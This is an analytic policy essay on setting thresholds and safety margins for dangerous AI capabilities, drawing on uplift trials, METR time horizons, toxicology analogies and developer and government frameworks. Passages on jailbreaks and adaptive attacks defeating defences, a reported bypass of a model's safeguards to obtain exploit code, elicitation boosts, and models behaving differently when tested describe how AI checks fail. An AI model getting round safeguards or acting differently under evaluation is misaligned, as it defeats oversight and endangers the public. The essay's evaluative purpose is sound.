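Harder tests now become outdated sooner than they used to. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. If a test's hardest tasks were eight times as long as those models can complete today, models would be able to complete them in two years at the first rate and in 14 months at the second. Up to two years may pass between reviews of the EU's Code, so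 at the second rate the test could be outdated before the next review.

A test can also be too hard to be useful. Almost everyone in the RAND trial failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI, so those attacks couldn't reveal a difference between the groups. Active Site's main outcome had a similar problem, and the researchers learned more from the intermediate steps.

### How each approach would read the evidence

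If everyone accepted the figures above, a regulator in mid-2025 with a pass mark on virology questions would probably have refused o3, which scored far above any mark set near expert level. The laboratory trial wouldn't have changed that decision, because the rule depends only on the test. I think most supporters of pass marks would see this as an argument for a different test.

A developer that applies the "cannot rule out" rule to its capability threshold would find that the trial does not rule out significant help to novices, because the interval reaches 2.62 and progress was better on nearly every step. A less cautious developer could cite the same trial as proof that the threshold is far from being reached.

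Analysts who start from a tolerable level of risk might care most about the control group, in which 6.6 per cent of novices succeeded without AI. That measurement replaces a guess. The forecasters' median estimates of this rate had ranged from 8 per cent among superforecasters to 30 per cent among virologists.

For those who weigh the consequences of mistakes, the null result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous, but not by much. Suppose an analyst had put a 10 per cent chance on AI doubling the odds of success, and the only alternative was no effect. A trial with a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling would find nothing 64 per cent of the time if the doubling were real, and about 95 per cent of the time if there were no effect. After a null result, the analyst's estimate should fall from 10 per cent to about 7. Both figures are above a 1 per cent cutoff, so the verdict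 under that cutoff would not change.

In a safety case, the trial would support a claim that novices can't do the work even with the model's help. An assessor would ask whether the model was among those tested and whether the likely attackers are novices. After Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis, a developer could hardly use the trial as evidence for that claim about a 2026 model.

### A trial that could settle more of the question

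The most useful study for a regulator would be a randomised trial that measures completed work and is large enough to rule out a stated amount of uplift. The regulator would announce that amount before the trial, like the margin in a non-inferiority trial.

The main difficulty is the number of participants a trial needs. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed whether or not they have AI, a trial needs roughly 265 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.5 or more. Ruling out a multiple of 1.15, the strictest cutoff in the illustrative terrorism case, would take more than 11,000 people in each group. Existing studies are far smaller, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists trials with as few as eight participants.

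A trial's result also depends on the comparison group. Comparing a model's users with people who have only the internet measures how much AI adds in total, while comparing them with users of an existing model measures how much one more release adds. A full trial would include both groups. The developer Reflection made the second comparison before releasing its model Beam, by testing whether it helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3 did. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and that its result wasn't statistically significant.

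Trials would also need to include people other than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for different levels of expertise, and measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. Skilled teams start from a higher level, so they may gain less in relative terms and still become more dangerous. According to METR's essay, trials with experts will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

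No developer could run a trial like this for every release. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. The essay proposes running such trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy. With several models at different benchmark scores in the same trial, a regulator could see whether uplift rises with the score, and roughly what score corresponds to the limit. The trial results would support a pass mark set at that score, at least until the models or the ways people use them changed.

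The proposal assumes that developers can tighten safeguards if a later trial turns out badly. They can't do this once a model's weights are public, so open-weight models would need the trial before release. Even a perfect trial ends when the participants finish the task, so the regulator would still depend on forecasts of how many people would try it in earnest and how much damage they would do.

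## How large a safety margin should be

Because test results predict harm so loosely, a cautious regulator puts the cutoff some way short of the point thought to be dangerous. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to keep such a margin, and lists what it has to allow for:

- The model may become more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, because testers didn't draw out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been wrong before.
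- People may get round the safeguards, switch them off or subvert them.

The margin must also be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code doesn't specify how large it should be. A developer that stops 10 per cent short of the danger point and one that stops at a hundredth of it could both claim to comply, provided they describe their margins in the Model Report. Developers can calculate an allowance for sampling error from the number of test queries. The errors on the Code's list are harder to estimate because the test provides little information about them.

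### What testers fail to draw out

An attacker may put more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than its testers did. The Code therefore asks developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the usual methods: more computing time, better tools, better prompts, and fine-tuning (brief extra training on a particular kind of task).

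A tester who records the best of a model's five attempts at each problem can report a much higher score than one who records only the first, even if nothing else about the test differs.

More elaborate methods also produce large gains. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei et al., 2025) found that an attacker with eight hours on a single high-end chip could raise an AI agent's score on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40 per cent. AISI's study of multi-step cyberattacks found that letting models read and write ten times as much text during each attempt raised performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. This required no special skill from the person running the model.

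In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving models after training. They found that most techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

A regulator can't use these percentages directly as a margin, because solving 40 per cent more puzzles doesn't make a model 40 per cent more dangerous, and the gains differ by task and by model. But the percentages do show that a margin of a few per cent would be too small. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that outsiders may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing the risk. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff, so it can also use its own progress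 as evidence.

Evaluations can also overstate what a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. A model may also behave differently during testing, and extra effort from the testers may not correct for that.

### What changes after approval

The margin has to cover any increase in what a model can do before its next assessment, which for the most capable models is usually due within six months under the Code. After the test, users will have newer techniques than even perfect testers could have used. They may also connect the model to better tools, or its developer may train it further.

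In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic left a safety margin in case someone fine-tuned or stole a model in the months after testing, but it called the size of these future effects "very difficult" to estimate. It had no better way to measure improvements in elicitation than by elapsed time, so it required a new assessment after six months.

The pace of new models provides a rough upper limit. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. After *t* months it will have grown by a factor of

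2^(*t* / 3.6),

which is 3.2 after six months and 10 after a year.

This describes a succession of models, each with new training. A single approved model that gains only better tools and prompts will probably improve more slowly, so a factor of three looks like a pessimistic allowance for six months of improvement after approval.

The trend applies more directly to a developer that tests its models at intervals and wants a warning before any of them reaches the danger point. If it tests every six months, the warning level has to be about a third of the danger point, because after one model tests just below the warning level, the developer could produce another three times as capable before the next test. When the time horizon was doubling every seven months, a warning level at 55 per cent of the danger point would have been enough. The developer could keep roughly that level today by testing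 every three months.

### How far to trust the measurements

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures to allow for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

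The uncertainty also grows as models' abilities exceed what the tests can measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. A regulator allowing for this error alone would need a margin several times larger than any a structural engineer would use.

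The Code also lists the accuracy of similar past assessments as a consideration, and Cotra's forecasts are a small example. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the software forecasts were much too conservative. Yet in November, Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, close to the original median. They used new and harder tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the episode shows that an expert's revised forecast can be as uncertain as the original.

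The same multiple also does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A tenfold margin therefore gives more protection in some parts of the scale than in others.

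### Safeguards that passed their first test

Researchers have repeatedly broken safeguards that looked strong when their designers tested them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which had stopped almost every attack in the originally reported tests. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

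Those were research designs, and determined specialists attacked them. Safeguards on real products also have a poor record, though it is improving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its experts found universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests, in every system they tested. The time they needed to find one rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

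A small drop in a safeguard's success rate can greatly increase harm. If filters stop 95 per cent of attacks in testing but 80 per cent in use, four times as many attacks get through. In the invented example of Heron, the regulator considered $10 million a year in extra losses dangerous and set the cutoff at $5 million. A model might just meet that cutoff with safeguards that stop 80 per cent of attacks. If the safeguards stopped only 60 per cent, losses would reach $10 million, using up the whole margin. If they failed completely, losses would be $25 million.

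### A hundredfold for food, half as much again for aircraft

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they set a safe daily intake for a food additive. They can't test harmful doses on people, so they feed the additive to animals and look for the highest dose that causes no visible harm. By default, they then divide that dose by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

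The 100-fold safety margin is the product of two factors of ten. One allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than others. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the FDA set out this reasoning in 1954. The tens were round numbers that seemed prudent rather than measurements.

Toxicologists later used data to split each factor into two parts, one for how the body absorbs and removes a substance and one for how strongly the tissues react to it. For differences between animals and people, the usual split is 4 times 2.5. If a company has good measurements of one part for its own chemical, it can use them in place of the default. The hundredfold factor began as a convention and remains one where nobody has better evidence, but a company can justify a smaller margin with research. In 1996, the US Congress increased the margin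 for pesticides by adding a further factor of up to ten to protect children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe.

Aircraft engineers use a much smaller factor of 1.5. They multiply the greatest load they expect a structure to meet in service by this factor, then show that the structure can bear the result for at least three seconds without failing. The factor dates from the 1930s and was also a convention, although experience supported it. Accounts of its origin usually mention the good record of aircraft already built to about that strength, and the aluminium alloys of the time, which broke at roughly 1.5 times the stress that permanently bent them.

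The factor of 1.5 has been defensible since then because of the quality of the evidence around it. Engineers know their materials, measure loads in flight, inspect aircraft for cracks and bend a full-size wing until it breaks. When Airbus did this with the A380 in 2006, the wing failed just short of 1.5 times the greatest expected load, and the company strengthened it.

AI testing is more like toxicology. Testers use a substitute, such as a practice network, and have to allow for attackers who differ in skill and determination. Unlike a food additive, though, an AI system can acquire new tools months after approval. Toxicologists also have the same unit, milligrams per kilogram, on both sides of their calculation, which AI testers don't. The safety factors of 100 and 1.5 used in other fields are no reason to choose the same number for AI. But AI testers can use toxicologists' method of giving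 each source of error its own factor and replacing that factor when someone measures the error.

### A margin worked from start to finish

Suppose analysts conclude that a model would cause intolerable losses from cyberattacks if its time horizon reached 160 hours, or four working weeks. The figure is hypothetical, and it assumes that performance on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, is a good enough guide to hacking ability. The regulator then needs to know how much closer to that point a model might be than its measured horizon suggests.

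The table gives a middle estimate and a bad case for each error. The analysts think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the error is larger than the bad case. A factor of 3 means the model is as dangerous as one with three times its measured horizon.

| Source of error | Middle estimate | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Testers didn't draw out the model's best performance | 1.5 | 3 |
| Tools and techniques improve in the six months after approval | 1.5 | 3 |
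| Safeguards work less well than in testing | 1.5 | 3 |
| The measured horizon is wrong | 1 | 2.3 |

The factor of 2.3 is ErnestScribbler's figure, treated here as a bad case. The factor of 3 for later improvement is a pessimistic allowance based on METR's trend. The other factors are guesses and would need to be justified in a real analysis.

The simplest way to get a total is to multiply the bad cases:

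3 × 3 × 3 × 2.3 = 62.

The cutoff is then 160 / 62, or 2.6 hours. This is easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but it assumes that all four errors are large at once. If the errors are independent, the chance of a total error as large as 62 is only about 1 in 1,900, while the analysts meant to guard against a 1 in 20 chance.

The alternative is to combine whole distributions. Assume that each error follows a lognormal distribution, in which being twice the middle estimate is as likely as being half of it. If *m* is the middle estimate for each error and *b* is its bad case, the margin that covers the total error 19 times out of 20 is

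(product of all the *m*) × exp(√(sum of all the ln(*b* / *m*)²)).

The middle estimates multiply to 3.4, and the second part comes to 4.3. The margin is therefore about 14.5, and the cutoff is 11 hours.

We can apply these cutoffs to five measured time horizons. Cotra gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page, gives 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and at least 16 for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The best public models of November 2026, which we count as one entry, reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks.

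| How the regulator sets the margin | Margin | Cutoff | Models that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 1 | 160 hours | 0 of 5 |
| Multiply the middle estimates | 3.4 | 47 hours | 0 of 5 |
| Combine distributions, independent errors | 14.5 | 11 hours | 3 of 5 |
| Combine distributions, correlated errors | 34 | 4.7 hours | 5 of 5 |
| Multiply the bad cases | 62 | 2.6 hours | 5 of 5 |

The fourth row assumes a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of errors. Some correlation is likely. If testers overlook a useful tool, attackers may discover it later, and the same oversight then appears both as under-elicitation and as improvement after approval. A weak testing team may also misjudge the safeguards. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the bad cases would all occur together, and multiplying them would be correct.

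Combining distributions is better in principle because it lets a regulator choose how much total error to guard against. But the choice between 11 and 4.7 hours depends on a correlation that nobody has measured. I would still prefer combining distributions to multiplication, provided the regulator publishes the assumed correlation along with the factors, so that anyone who thinks a correlation of 0.5 is too high can object.

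Opus 4.6 fails the 11-hour cutoff by one hour, although its confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If METR could reduce the bad case for measurement error from 2.3 to 1.5, the margin would fall to 12 and the cutoff would rise to 13.4 hours, so Opus 4.6 would pass without any change to the model. This gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, as happens in toxicology.

A margin of 14.5 also equals about 14 months of progress at METR's estimate of the current rate. That would be a long time to keep useful models off the market if models that failed were refused approval. If failing instead triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards, as it usually does under a capability threshold, 14 months might be about how long a developer needs to build and test them.

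### Buffers that developers have stated

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical safety margin in terms of "effective compute", which counts both the computation used to train a model and improvements in how well the training uses it. Anthropic aimed to have its tests give a warning when a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the amount at the danger point, and to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

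A model that just avoided the warning at one test could have four times as much effective compute at the next. Its compute would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 to reach the danger point, so training could continue while the tests ran. Anthropic also planned to retest every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

Turning the sixfold buffer into a test score was harder. To test autonomy, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it set the warning threshold at passing 50 per cent of the tasks. It called this figure a conservative way to implement the buffer, but showed no calculation connecting it to a factor of six. Davidson and colleagues' estimates suggest another weakness, since a single new technique worth a fivefold increase in training compute would have used up most of the buffer.

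The buffer also had an upper limit. If a model triggered the warning but turned out to be further from danger than the policy intended, Anthropic could write new tests and continue training. When a developer can reduce a margin it considers too large, someone needs to check that it also widens margins that are too small.

By May 2025, Anthropic had dropped the factor of six. It still reassessed models after a fourfold increase, but asked only whether a model was "sufficiently far" below the threshold. If a model was just below it, the officer in charge could allow an increase of less than fourfold before the stronger safeguards were ready. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

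Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) had a similar plan. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, using "early warning evaluations" with an "adequate safety buffer". Anthropic's factor of six would only have covered the increase in compute between these tests, so an adequate buffer would have had to be larger.

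Google DeepMind's 2026 framework keeps the early-warning tests and adds "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that may reach a dangerous capability before the next full assessment. It states the buffer's purpose but not its size. The company may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up, and may also move it if a model triggers it while still far from the dangerous level. That flexibility is sensible when the doubling time can change, but outsiders can't tell whether moving a threshold has made the buffer larger or smaller.

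OpenAI's margin, the "cannot rule out" rule, has no fixed size either. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests that developers set the risk threshold for Anthropic's third safety level, or its equivalent, a hundred times lower than the one for the fourth. If the fourth level began at a 1 in 10,000 annual risk before safeguards, the third would begin at 1 in a million. This gap separates two levels of protection and isn't an allowance for particular errors, but it would give a developer time to notice that it had underestimated a model.

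Most published frameworks offer less than this. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often fail to include the safety margins that regulatory documents call for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares five developers' frameworks with Measure 4.1 and records no margin for any of them. Several of these developers have since published fuller versions, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says these still "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", and a margin can't be measured without a threshold.

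The same gap exists for safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks and found none with a measurable standard such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. Nine of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as more capable attackers or cheaper elicitation. A developer that doesn't monitor those changes could start with a large enough margin and not notice when it was gone.

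## Who may set the tolerance, and whether the line holds

Before setting a safety margin, someone has to decide where the danger point is. Analysts can estimate the losses from cyberattacks at each level of AI capability, but they have no special authority to decide how much loss other people should tolerate.

### Four candidates

Developers know their models best and can act fastest. When OpenAI's staff concluded one evening in August 2026 that they couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, OpenAI announced it the next day, faster than any legislature works. But knowing a model well helps a developer estimate harm, not decide how much harm others should accept. The developer also collects the revenue from a release, while strangers bear most of the losses. Heron's developer may sincerely think a useful product justifies $10 million a year in extra ransomware losses, but the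 small companies that would pay the $10 million may disagree.

Elected governments have a better claim to decide for those companies, because voters can remove a government. A government can also bind every developer at once. A letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), also signed by Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked that any AI law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. But officials usually know less about the models than developers do, and may have motives of their own. The Center for American Progress warns that a president with sole control over releases could hold back one company's model and let through one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

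Legislatures have a stronger mandate than regulators but seldom choose numbers themselves. More often they write a phrase into the law, such as the "adequate margin of safety" in the US Clean Air Act, and leave an agency to turn it into a limit.

Engineers from many organisations agree on methods through standards bodies, and regulators often adopt the results, as China did for its tests of AI services. Companies can also draft standards among themselves. In June 2026, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a scale that would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. The scale would help a regulator compare two jailbreaks, but not decide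 which score is too high. If the companies added a cutoff, it would be set by people with a commercial interest in getting models approved.

The people who would suffer the harm have the most direct claim to set the tolerance. Officials could survey them, but the answers would depend on the wording. An annual risk of death of 1 in 10 million sounds negligible, yet in a country of 340 million people it means 34 deaths a year. The same person might accept the risk when it is described the first way and reject it when it is described the second way. Officials could instead convene a randomly chosen group to question experts for several days before deciding. Its members would have time to notice that the two descriptions are equivalent, although someone would still have to pick the experts.

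### The Oxford and OECD survey

Researchers from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked specialists which of these groups they would trust (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). In autumn 2024 the team invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 took part. Academia, government, business and civil society each supplied between a fifth and just over a quarter of the respondents, and 31 per cent of respondents lived in the US.

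Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They could skip questions, and about 127 answered the one on who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
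| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

Respondents gave the lowest score of all 98 statements to the idea that companies alone should set thresholds. They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies might play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model had crossed a threshold.

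They wanted advice from academics (1.43) and civil society (1.28) more than from the general public (0.66), and some pointed out that the public often lacks technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ask the public which hacking tasks a test should include, but a weaker reason to leave people out of choosing the tolerance, since they can have a view on how much ransomware is too much without knowing how malware works.

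A panel also needs a rule for settling disagreements. Suppose five members would tolerate extra losses of $1 million, $2 million, $5 million, $10 million and $20 million a year. Heron's estimate is $6 million, so it fails if the panel uses the median ($5 million) and passes if the panel uses the average ($7.6 million). If every member has a veto, the limit is $1 million, so Heron fails again.

Respondents were less sure how to justify a risk threshold. They gave mild and almost equal support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59), and were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02). They wanted thresholds in general to be enforceable (1.46), but were neutral (0.00) on a strict rule that a company may not release a model that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable.

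People from business averaged −0.08 on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. A company that doesn't base its capability thresholds on risk thresholds never has to publish how much harm it would accept.

Schuett and colleagues also report a public consultation with six open questions, which drew 45 responses. Twelve stressed expert assessment and eight stressed consulting the public. One respondent objected to risk thresholds because "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Anyone could respond, but the 45 volunteers heard about the consultation from an OECD blog, emails or LinkedIn, so they are not a representative sample of the public. The expert sample wasn't random either, and the expert survey didn't ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool.

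### Whether developers' own lines hold

The arrangement respondents liked least is close to the one in use, so it matters whether companies keep to the limits they set. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded a score, supporting quotations and their reasons for each company on each criterion.

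Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but a company that copied the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the best practices would have scored 75 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

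No company scored as high as 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has changed a tolerance it never stated. The researchers found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. They add that outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a retreat without a log of changes and reasons. xAI, for example, removed its two pass marks without explanation. Anthropic loosened its promises in 2026 but at least provided a log and a reason.

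The scores measure what companies have written, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also involve subjective judgement, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

A company that learns its test was misleading ought to change it, so a revision isn't necessarily a retreat. One sign of a retreat is that the revision changes the verdict on a model the company is about to release. If Heron's developer estimated losses of $6 million a week and then raised its weekly limit from $5 million to $10 million, the change would clearly look like a retreat. The developer could avoid this suspicion by applying a looser limit only to models it hasn't yet tested.

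OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the best evidence that a developer can keep to a limit it set for itself under pressure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment and to suit more capable models. It had previously left some training runs with tools unmonitored, but by then it already required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring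 uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the amount being monitored.

These changes made the rules stricter, cost OpenAI money and slowed it down. But they followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework just as it had to decide on the first model to reach the top level. Under the 2025 text, a committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions. OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations as its approach develops, but it hasn't promised any of them a veto.

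### Publishing the line under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives an outside authority some power to enforce these promises. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The framework must also describe how they apply safeguards based on those assessments, and how they review whether the safeguards are adequate when deciding on a release.

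The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. This definition gives the severity half of a risk threshold but uses the word "material" in place of a probability, and the developer decides how large a risk to accept.

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This partly addresses the SaferAI researchers' complaint about unexplained changes, although the justification may still be poor.

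*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but what legally counts as a violation is unclear. The fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company in this group. The law also gives developers a reason to be vague, because a prosecutor would struggle to show that a company had failed to exercise "an overall judgment", whereas anyone can check a promise to keep a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2.

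### US federal review without a published cutoff

The US government has gone further than California by stopping a release, but it has published less about its reasons. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points about the federal review of new models that were still unclear in October 2026, including which models the review covers and who has access to the framework that governs it. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and argues this most fully in an earlier article for the Center for American Progress, which holds that the government's actions together amount to a licensing regime, although no single action created one.

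The first step was an executive order of 2 June, which called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. The order disclaimed any power to require a licence. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, it also required agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached that threshold. It determines which models the government reviews, but nobody has published a threshold for passing the review.

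On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The department's letter didn't give specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

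Anthropic says the cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. If the tests are right, this is a strong argument that the bypass added little marginal risk. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the public has no comparable account of the government's evidence.

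The government let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as wanting to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer couldn't tell from this whether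 a filter that blocked 95 per cent of attempts would have been enough, or whether the promises mattered more than the filter.

OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad launch. Yet a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial may be formally correct, but OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order, because its main rival had just lost its best product for 19 days.

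Some of the criteria leaked in August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. A month later, a source told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework leaves out open models, for which testing before release is most valuable. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers worry the framework could entrench large companies' closed models as the "government-approved" choice.

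### The benzene case

A government that refuses a product may have to defend its limit in court, and American rulings show what that defence requires. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the workplace air limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The old limit came from a private standards body. OSHA had good evidence of harm at high concentrations but little at or below 10 parts per million. It assumed that no level was safe, and its policy in such cases was to set the lowest limit industry could feasibly meet.

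The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, by five votes to four, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. According to the lead opinion, the law required OSHA to show first that existing exposure posed a "significant risk" and that a lower limit would reduce it. The opinion gave two extremes as examples. A one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly isn't significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA could choose where to draw the line between them. It could make cautious assumptions and didn't need scientific certainty, but it had to find that the risk was significant.

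The four dissenting judges thought this unfair to workers, who would bear the consequences of the uncertainty if the evidence was too thin for an estimate. They were partly right. OSHA spent years on a new assessment, which estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million. This supported OSHA's original limit of 1 part per million, but OSHA did not adopt that limit again until 1987, nine years after its first attempt. The limit is still in force. OSHA has since taken one in a thousand, a figure one judge's opinion gave as an example, as its usual guide to a significant risk.

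OSHA's reasoning in 1978 resembles the "cannot rule out" rule that AI developers use. A company may adopt that rule, but an agency under a law like OSHA's could lose in court if it refused to approve a model merely because nobody had shown it to be safe. But the decision interpreted one statute, and Congress can write a different one. Drug law, for example, puts the burden of proof on the company, so the FDA may refuse a drug for lack of evidence.

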